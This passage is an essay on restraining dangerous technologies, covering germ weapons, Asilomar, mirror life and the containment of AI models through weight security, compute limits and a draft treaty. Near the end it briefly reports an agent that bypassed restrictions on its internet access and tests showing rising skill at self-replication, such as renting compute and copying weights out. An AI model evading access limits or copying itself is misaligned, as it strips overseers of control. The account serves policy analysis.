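Researchers can do all of this with harmless organisms. They should run the models without safeguards, under supervision, to measure how much the models can help someone who has got around those safeguards. Such a trial would show whether a model can replace a teacher, but only for the models tested, and it would not cover every step from a laboratory to a weapon. The 2025 trial ended in August and its results appeared the following February, so researchers would need to plan the next one before they knew which model it should test.

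## Can a line of research be stopped?

Secrecy and a shortage of skill only slow the spread of a technique that someone has already learned. Joy wanted people to stop before that point, and he praised the American decision to give up biological weapons as an example. How good an example it is depends on what the Americans gave up, who checked that they had done so, and how long they kept to the decision. The same questions apply to genetic engineering in the 1970s and to mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism. Many of the people who had hoped to create mirror life turned against the idea in 2024.

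### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare. He ordered the armed forces to dispose of their biological weapons and limited research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things make, which some officials had hoped to keep by classing them as chemical weapons. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre.

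Nixon gave up little that his generals valued by renouncing germ weapons. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, "A Farewell to Germs" (2002), shows that many officials thought the weapons too slow and unpredictable to be of much use. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would reply with nuclear weapons if anybody used germs against it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that others could copy germ weapons, the same point that impressed Joy thirty years later. Meselson reasoned that a country that already has the most expensive weapons is better off if nobody has cheap ones.

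No outsider checked that the United States kept its word. In 1975 a Senate committee found that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax, both for defensive research. Officials said this was legal, and it may have been, but whether such an experiment is defensive or offensive can depend on its purpose, which inspectors can't see. Still, as far as anyone outside the government knows, the United States has not gone back to making biological weapons in more than fifty years.

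### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

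The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature, and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist, had helped persuade the leadership that the new genetics could produce better weapons. By 1974 the government had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug organisation and ran much of the secret work. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

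In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson, who had helped bring about the American renunciation, found this plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

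Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy, had predicted this kind of suspicion, and von Neumann had predicted the cheating. The example supports Joy less than he thought, because the United States stopped when it suited its interests, while the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and expanded its program.

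The treaty may still have done some good. Nearly every country has joined, and no government openly defends biological weapons, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and buy equipment. But the United States says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies, and nobody has the power to inspect. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose companies' trade secrets. Joy had foreseen the trade-secret problem a year earlier.

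### The pause at Asilomar

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses.

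The pause held for about seven months, and by Berg's account everybody observed it. In February 1975 some 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a procedure:

1. Estimate how dangerous the new organism might be.
2. Choose a laboratory to match, from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms with airlocks.
3. For riskier work, also use a weakened host that can't survive outside the laboratory.
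4. Leave the most dangerous experiments undone for the time being.

The NIH turned this into official rules in June 1976. They applied only to researchers with federal money, though most companies said they would comply. The NIH loosened the rules after experiments suggested that the usual laboratory strain of bacterium was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

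Admirers of the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments point out that scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had been hurt, and that no recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic since. The absence of epidemics is weak evidence that the moratorium helped, because the experiments may have been safe all along. James Watson, who signed the letter calling for the moratorium, later regretted signing for that reason. But nobody could have been sure in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and a delay of only one or two years to find out was worthwhile.

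The critics mainly complain that the biologists decided what the meeting would discuss. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, and hardly anyone present spoke for the public. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". He says the participants didn't start setting guidelines until lawyers brought up liability. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was secretly using the same techniques for military purposes.

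Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists can give up a line of research than its reputation suggests. The biologists wanted to pursue genetic engineering, never proposed abandoning it, and agreed only to a short pause while they worked out how to do it. Even a pause might be hard to repeat, because, as Berg wrote in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, most of the scientists in 1975 worked for public institutions, and it is too late for such a pause once corporate scientists dominate a field.

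In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the programme included biological weapons, AI and the wider public. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than trying to agree on one set of rules. In one, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

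### How mirror life became a danger

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left hand and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of them.

In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at a US National Science Foundation workshop chose mirror bacteria as a project worth funding, according to Ornes. Such bacteria might manufacture mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly. The foundation gave a team money to work towards mirror cells: $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, or $4 million according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Funders in China and Germany also paid for mirror biology. John Glass,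 a synthetic biologist who was at the workshop, later noticed that no immunologist had attended.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studied catastrophic risks, raised the alarm. He had money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to look into biosecurity, and what he read about immunity and microbial growth worried him. In February 2022 he explained his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he took the problem to immunologists and ecologists, hoping that they would. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group of scientists tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. One of them was Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that she gave up her own work towards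 a mirror cell.

The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, numbered 38 and included two Nobel laureates. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Immune cells detect invaders with receptors that fit molecules of the normal handedness, so they might not notice a mirror bacterium.
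2. Viruses and amoebae keep ordinary bacteria in check, but most of them probably couldn't infect or digest a mirror one.
3. A mirror bacterium that could feed itself outdoors might therefore spread like an invasive species.
4. It would then be a permanent source of infection for people, animals and perhaps plants, and nobody could remove it.

Two of the researchers, writing in Think Global Health, estimated that the first mirror bacterium was 10 to 30 years away. They also explained why the safeguard that the Asilomar scientists relied on would not be enough. Designers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could later undo this. Merkle's broadcast architecture for nanomachines has a similar weakness.

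### The dissenters

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and might deprive patients of useful drugs. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, ranked mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. One of the experts Cara consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) didn't take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. The long timeline is a reason not to panic, but it doesn't show that such an organism would be safe, and the scientists who issued the warning also thought it was at least ten years off.

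Other objections concern the biology. Sugars called glycans occur in both mirror-image forms, even in germs, and the immune system can recognise both. A mirror bacterium might therefore not be completely invisible to it, though this doesn't show that the body could clear the infection. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, was relaxed at first because people can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies, which depend on handed receptors. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, explains that a mirror bacterium would also find less to eat than an ordinary one. How much less could determine whether it spread at all.

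Nobody can directly settle whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous without making them. Testing how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules would help, but a whole bacterium might behave differently. Esvelt thinks no one has yet seriously weakened the hypothesis, which is some evidence for it, because several of the people who tried badly wanted it to be false. But it is still a prediction about an organism that doesn't exist, so the right conclusion is probably that the danger is plausible and its size is unknown.

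### What scientists have given up so far

A 2025 article in Think Global Health said that, as far as its two authors knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise knew of no group trying to make a mirror organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) is a little less reassuring, because it mentions that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell.

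Giving up mirror cells has required little sacrifice, and no company has lost a product. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates among the 38, told Harvard Magazine in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that people once wanted mirror cells for mass-producing mirror molecules, until better chemistry made the cells unnecessary. The other motive was the challenge of making them, which biologists may regret losing.

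It is harder to decide how far short of a mirror organism research should stop. Adamala would stop before making mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward once mirror versions existed. Stopping there would mean giving up something Zhu wants to develop, because mirror ribosomes might make useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. Von Neumann said that nobody could separate the lions from the lambs, and here the same ribosome may be both useful and dangerous.

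By late 2026, most of the rules concern funding. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. Applicants must state in writing whether their work falls under the ban, and the national review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not each year. The policy has no specific provision on ribosomes. Universities that take federal money must also report dangerous work funded by others, though the ban does not cover it.

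Elsewhere there are mostly recommendations. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and other charities have said that they won't pay for research leading to such cells. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear "red lines" and a global forum to set them. *The Economist* asked regulators in October to act before mirror life becomes real. But *Слишком опасно. Ученые бьют тревогу из-за новой формы жизни* (Andreev, 2026), a Russian news report, cited a scientist named Shmakov, who thinks a total ban would only do harm.

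Kalra and colleagues at the research institute RAND think it is too risky for regulators to wait and see, because there may be few warning signs and the first success might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. If so, von Neumann's advice to rely on a long series of small decisions fails, because people would have no chance to correct a mistake. Kalra and colleagues also advise against secrecy, and want the United States to work with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects somebody else is trying. Nixon's decision also had the merit of not depending on what a rival did. A suspicious government could keep such a promise fairly easily, because a mirror bacterium would be a very poor weapon that also infected the people who released it.

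### Why this warning worked and Joy's didn't

The idea was decades old by 2024. In 1992 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and asked the people who might make them to think about it first, but nobody stopped. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recalls that when *Wired* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror germs in 2010, his first answer was reassuring. In 2024 he signed the warning about them. The danger and the central argument had been much the same for most of that time, so something else must have changed.

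Relman says that the danger was almost purely theoretical twenty years ago. Advances in chemistry helped change that. By the early 2020s, laboratories had made mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA. This made the warning believable, but nobody yet had a product, a factory or a career that depended on finishing the organism. Joy's argument came at a worse time, because nanotechnology was too far away to worry most people and genetics was already an industry.

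Esvelt and Relman also had time and money to check whether mirror cells would be dangerous. Open Philanthropy paid for some of the early work, and the group recruited immunologists, ecologists and the people most likely to build a mirror cell, including Adamala, who gave up her own work on one. Joy, by contrast, wrote his essay largely on his own and asked other people to give up their research.

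The 2024 group also made a far narrower request than Joy, who wanted limits on the pursuit of knowledge in three fields. The group wanted nobody to make one kind of organism, but wanted work on mirror molecules to continue. This resembles what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment.

The difference is easier to see with a rough formula. Stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the technology would cause a catastrophe if somebody made it, *q* is how much stopping reduces the chance that somebody makes it, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe and *C* is the benefit that people give up. In these terms, Max More's objection to Joy was that *q* was close to zero and *C* was enormous. With mirror life, *C* is small, and *q* may be quite large because few laboratories could do the work. Reasonable people can therefore disagree a good deal about *p* and still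 favour stopping.

But the restraint is less than two years old, and nobody could have broken it by making a mirror bacterium, because nobody knows how. That also makes it easier for scientists to promise not to make one. The Think Global Health article seems to support this view, since it calls for rules to replace self-restraint and says it is hard to imagine stopping a determined person once the technology is feasible.

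### Technologies that nobody built

A few cases can't show how often restraint works. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, "Paths Untaken", that restraint may be more common than people think. A technology that somebody builds leaves behind products, companies and museum exhibits, while one that people quietly drop may leave only a few memos, perhaps secret ones. People who conclude that nobody ever stops may be relying on a historical record that omits most of the cases in which someone did.

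Project Pluto was an American plan for a low-flying missile powered by a nuclear reactor. Engineers ran a full-scale engine on the ground in 1964, and the government cancelled the project weeks later. The missile would have spread radiation along its path, including over allies. But the armed forces also had ballistic missiles by then, which were faster and harder to stop. Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered missile, so even a good example of restraint may prove temporary.

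Project Pluto also illustrates the reply to Maas that people mostly give up things they don't much want. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, listed many restrained technologies in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", and wondered whether some nuclear, biological and chemical weapons aren't very useful. AI Impacts then began a project on "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people could have developed and had a strong incentive to. Limiting the project to these cases is sensible, though it is hard to measure the incentive to develop something that nobody tried to sell.

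Both points can be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that people seriously consider 100 technologies, build 70 and drop 30 because of the danger. If historians remember all 70 but only 6 of the others, restraint will seem to happen about 8 per cent of the time instead of 30. But if 25 of the 30 had little appeal, people resisted only 5 of the 75 that tempted them, or about 7 per cent. The two corrections nearly cancel out here, but nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which correction is larger.

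Some of the better candidates for a line of research that was stopped come from medicine. In the 1960s some children who received an experimental vaccine against group A streptococcus developed rheumatic fever. American regulators effectively barred such vaccines in 1979 and did not lift the rule until about 2006. The bacterium kills around half a million people a year, so a good vaccine could have saved many lives. Governments and doctors have also almost entirely avoided editing the genes of human embryos to produce children. He Jiankui, who did this in China in 2018, went to prison.

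These cases show that restraint can last for decades even when the technology is valuable, but also that it can be a mistake. The streptococcus rule may have led to many deaths if a safe vaccine was within reach. The essays' arguments about how common restraint is can't settle whether a particular case was wise.

Geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate that von Neumann foresaw in 1955, is harder to classify. No government has tried to cool the planet, although a large volcanic eruption in 1991 showed that particles high in the atmosphere can do so. Public opposition has stopped some small experiments. But most governments have not strongly wanted geoengineering so far, and that could change as the world warms.

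### When stopping seems to work

| | What people gave up | What it cost them | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons and stocks, but not defensive research | Little, because they had nuclear weapons | Congress and journalists, afterwards | It has held, apart from a store of toxin found in 1975 |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons, 1972 | The same, on paper | A weapon its leaders wanted | Nobody with a right to enter | It cheated until at least 1992 |
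| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment, temporarily | A delay to work they wanted to do | Colleagues, then funders | About seven months, then rules that loosened |
| Streptococcus vaccines, 1979 | Vaccines made from the bacterium | Possibly many lives | A regulator that had to approve every trial | About 27 years |
| Mirror cells, 2024 | One kind of organism, but not mirror molecules | Little so far | Mostly funders | It is holding, though nobody can make one yet |

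The most important condition for stopping a line of research seems to be that little is lost by stopping. The Americans had a better deterrent than germ weapons, and the mirror biologists had another way to make their molecules. This condition isn't strictly necessary, because the streptococcus rule lasted although a vaccine would have been valuable. In that case, though, a regulator could refuse permission for any American trial, and companies could hardly sell a vaccine in secret.

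Whether anyone gains by cheating matters almost as much. The Soviet leaders thought that secret germ weapons would give them an advantage, and nobody could inspect their laboratories. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause might have got a paper out first, but publishing it would have exposed the violation, and colleagues who were angry about it might have refereed the biologist's later papers. Scientists can police each other when the reward for cheating is publication, but they have far less power over people who never intended to publish.

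Research is also easier to stop if the people who would do it are few and belong to the same profession. Influenza researchers managed a voluntary pause in 2012 largely for this reason. Having few funders can also help, since most academic biologists depend on grants. The companies Joy described didn't depend on a few funders, because investors would pay for anything that looked profitable. An opinion column in Mint, *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, asks whether the stakes in AI are too high for a halt like the one over mirror life. AI companies' pauses have been limited to particular models and training runs.

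People also need to know what they are giving up. "No mirror bacteria" is a clear rule. "No germ weapons" was also clear, though it was hard to apply to some defensive research. Joy's request to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge was much vaguer, and a biologist who agreed with it might not have known which experiments to stop.

Mirror life meets most of these conditions now, but that may change. If mirror ribosomes prove useful for making drugs, companies will want them, more people will learn to work with them, and the remaining steps to a mirror cell will get cheaper. The UN board has warned that progress on mirror molecules could allow more people to attempt a mirror organism. A binding rule would be easier to agree on now, when hardly anyone would lose money because of it.

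## Can trained AI models be contained?

Biologists could give up work on mirror life before anyone had made a mirror cell, but capable AI models already exist. Companies earn billions of dollars from them, and anyone can download some of them. How much people can still contain depends on which ingredient of AI they try to control.

| What goes into a model | Can people copy it at almost no cost? | What slows its spread |
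|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | Very little, once the paper is out |
| Trained weights | Yes, if they have the file | The developer's security, and the chips needed to run the file |
| Training data | Yes, though collecting and cleaning it is expensive | Private collections and licences |
| Chips | No | A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones |
| Engineering skill | No | People learn it on the job, though they take it with them when they leave |

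### A skill in a file

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret and sell access to the model over the internet. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

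A weight file is hard to class as either explicit or tacit knowledge. It can be copied as easily as a formula, but nobody can read it to learn how to do what the model does, and even the model's makers can't fully explain how it works. Yet anyone who has the file can use the model's capabilities immediately. PCR machines also turned a technician's skill into a product, but a factory has to build each machine, whereas copying a weight file costs almost nothing.

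Joy's remark that ideas cost nothing to copy therefore applies better to model weights than to most of what he was writing about. But anyone who has the weights still needs chips to run them. For a physical task, they may also lack the skill to act on the model's answers, as most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial seem to have lacked it.

A model's capabilities can also spread without anyone copying its file. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one, so anyone who buys access to a model can collect some of the material needed to imitate it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, though several of those laboratories dispute it.

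### How far behind the open models are

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. It compared the models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, the lag was the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

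This method favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four.

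The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the lag in hacking skills, where a delay is clearly useful. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model from the previous November. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than the first used tasks.

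That result may not hold for the newest models. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it was unclear from the earlier trend whether open models would match those jumps as quickly. A joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July, still performed significantly below the most recent closed models in preliminary tests.

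Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December the best open model had reached a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, the gap was 177 days. His comparison covers only public models, and companies may have had better private ones for some time. Tom's Hardware is more pessimistic about the Chinese developers, saying they could fall up to nine months behind as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and companies make distillation harder.

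If that happens, it will be good evidence that controls on chips and access can slow the spread of a capability. But even nine months is much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. Nobody has shown that the open developers needed stolen weights to get this close, so a company can keep its own weights perfectly secure and still see others offer much the same capability within a year.

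### From GPT-2 to the pauses of 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, in November.

OpenAI had already described its method, so others could reproduce the largest model. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics took this as proof that the fear was exaggerated, while defenders said nobody could have been sure in February. The same argument followed the pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.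 GPT-2 was a fairly harmless model to practise on, and the nine-month delay mainly showed that withholding a model doesn't work for long when others can afford to train their own.

The restricted releases of 2026 work differently because the companies don't publish the weights of their best models. They decide who may use a model, watch for misuse and can withdraw access. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to limit the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September, to a small group of testers. A developer that publishes its weights loses this control, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. When DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again.

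Companies have also begun to pause training. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

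Six weeks is less than half the shortest lag in Raschka's December figures, so a leading company could pause for that long and probably stay ahead of the open models. The greater risk is that a closed rival would overtake it. This may be why the pauses have been short, and why Amodei wants companies to coordinate them.

A discovery about encryption also tested secrecy that November. Unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic shared drafts with the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that other researchers learned of the result after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports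 that two weeks of rumours followed, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an encryption method used across the internet.

When Anthropic published the attack on 30 November, it revealed that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, told the Science Media Centre that there had been little reason to keep the result secret for so long, according to The Straits Times. That is easier to say once the result is known to be harmless, and Anthropic had needed time to test whether the attack could become practical. But the secret leaked while only a few people were supposed to know it, and the rumours were more alarming than the facts. If the attack had been practical, hostile governments would have learned from the rumours where to look.

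### Amodei's answer to Joy

Amodei discusses Joy's essay in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) and shares his fear that individuals could gain the ability to kill on a mass scale. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which rarely go together because someone who can make a dangerous pathogen has usually spent years in education and has a career to lose. A model that could guide an untrained person through each step would give the ability to people who have only the motive.

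Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, so scientific skill and the intent to kill many people do sometimes go together. Amodei's argument also assumes that a model can replace scientific training, and the laboratory evidence for that is still poor. But he explains better than Joy did why so few people have attempted such attacks, and why the past might be a bad guide to the future.

Amodei rejects relinquishment. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would soon build it anyway, and if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He therefore prefers safeguards on models, laws that require companies to disclose risks, better defences against disease and strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. This is close to Kurzweil's position, with more emphasis on controlling a scarce material. Amodei runs a company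 that would lose most of its business under relinquishment, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. However, Drexler made a similar argument in 1986, when he had no company to protect.

By September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei was asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. This seems to depart from his view in January that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, though he had also said then that a lead over China, protected by chip controls, would give the democracies some time to be cautious. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace themselves, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators, the one step of the three that a single company can take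 without slowing down.

### How a limit on computing power wears away

Governments could do what the companies haven't and set a legal limit on training. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long warned that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would measure training by the total number of calculations:

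- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an advanced chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, took roughly four times as much computing.

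The difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If a given capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*C* / *g*ᵗ

Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model now takes 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. If the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, it would drop below the limit in a little over four years, and a government could then approve the training without breaking the treaty.

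Cheating also gets easier. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their rated speed do about 2 × 10²³ operations. After less than six years, somebody could train the dangerous model on a legal, unmonitored cluster costing no more than a large house.

Three is at the bottom of the range. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the choice makes a large difference.

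| Yearly gain | Training falls below the ban | Sixteen chips could do it in a year | Training needs no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 2.7 years | 4 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

A government could keep the limit equally strict by lowering it every year. If the yearly gain were threefold, it would have to divide the limit by 243 over five years, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

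A steady yearly rate is also a simplification, because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was one such jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. But researchers made the past gains while publishing freely and with more computing for experiments every year, so a treaty that restricted their computing would probably slow progress too. The table therefore shows how sensitive a limit is to research, and is not a forecast of when one would fail.

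### Restricting the research itself

Because of these gains, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a limit on computing would fail without them. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would stay legal. The research ban is closer to Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge than anything in the Baruch Plan was. It has a partial precedent in the American law that made nuclear information secret as soon as it was created.

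They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute much to this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training uses approved methods. But an idea for better training can start on a whiteboard, without a mine or reactor for inspectors to find. Inspectors would also need to recognise unpublished methods, a problem the American consultants had noticed in 1946. Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

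Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has the will to adopt the treaty yet, and they propose building up to it in stages. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if China stopped too but nobody else did, the gain would be perhaps a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs almost every country to join, and the United States and China would have to be willing to enforce it against the rest.

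### Before and after a dangerous model exists

In August 2026 Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, argued that governments should prepare to restrain AI before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide.
2. Running the finished model takes only a few.
3. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone, because ordinary training spreads copies over many machines and saves others along the way.
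4. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips for as long as the model remained dangerous.
5. If someone published or stole the weights, stopping people from running them might be impossible.

The draft treaty's limit on chips illustrates the second step. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one of today's largest open models. The limit would make secret training slow and difficult, but it would still let anyone with half a million dollars run a trained model in private.

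The argument about irreversibility is convincing, and AISI, which is much less hostile to open models, agrees that publishing dangerous weights creates a permanent risk. It is less certain how much harm would follow. People can improve a published model by modifying it, but by then defenders may have far stronger models. That could help a great deal in computer security, where defenders can use those models to find and fix the flaws attackers would exploit. It would help less against an engineered disease, since people still have to make and distribute a vaccine.

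Another problem is that Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous merely because someone could modify it to help build a harmful one. A cautious government could say that of a great many models. He also accepts that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. He therefore has the same problem as Joy, who asked for restraint before anyone could prove the danger.

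Barnett's first steps are easier to justify because they would be useful under several policies. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. These steps would not stop research, and they would leave governments able to impose a stricter limit later. Tracking chips would resemble tracking uranium in 1946, although chips have an enormous range of harmless uses.

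### Models that copy themselves

A model that could copy itself and find its own computers would combine Joy's two fears: self-replication and knowledge that needs no rare materials. AISI has tested the skills involved, such as renting computers, obtaining money and copying weights out of a simple security system. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 said that success on these tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

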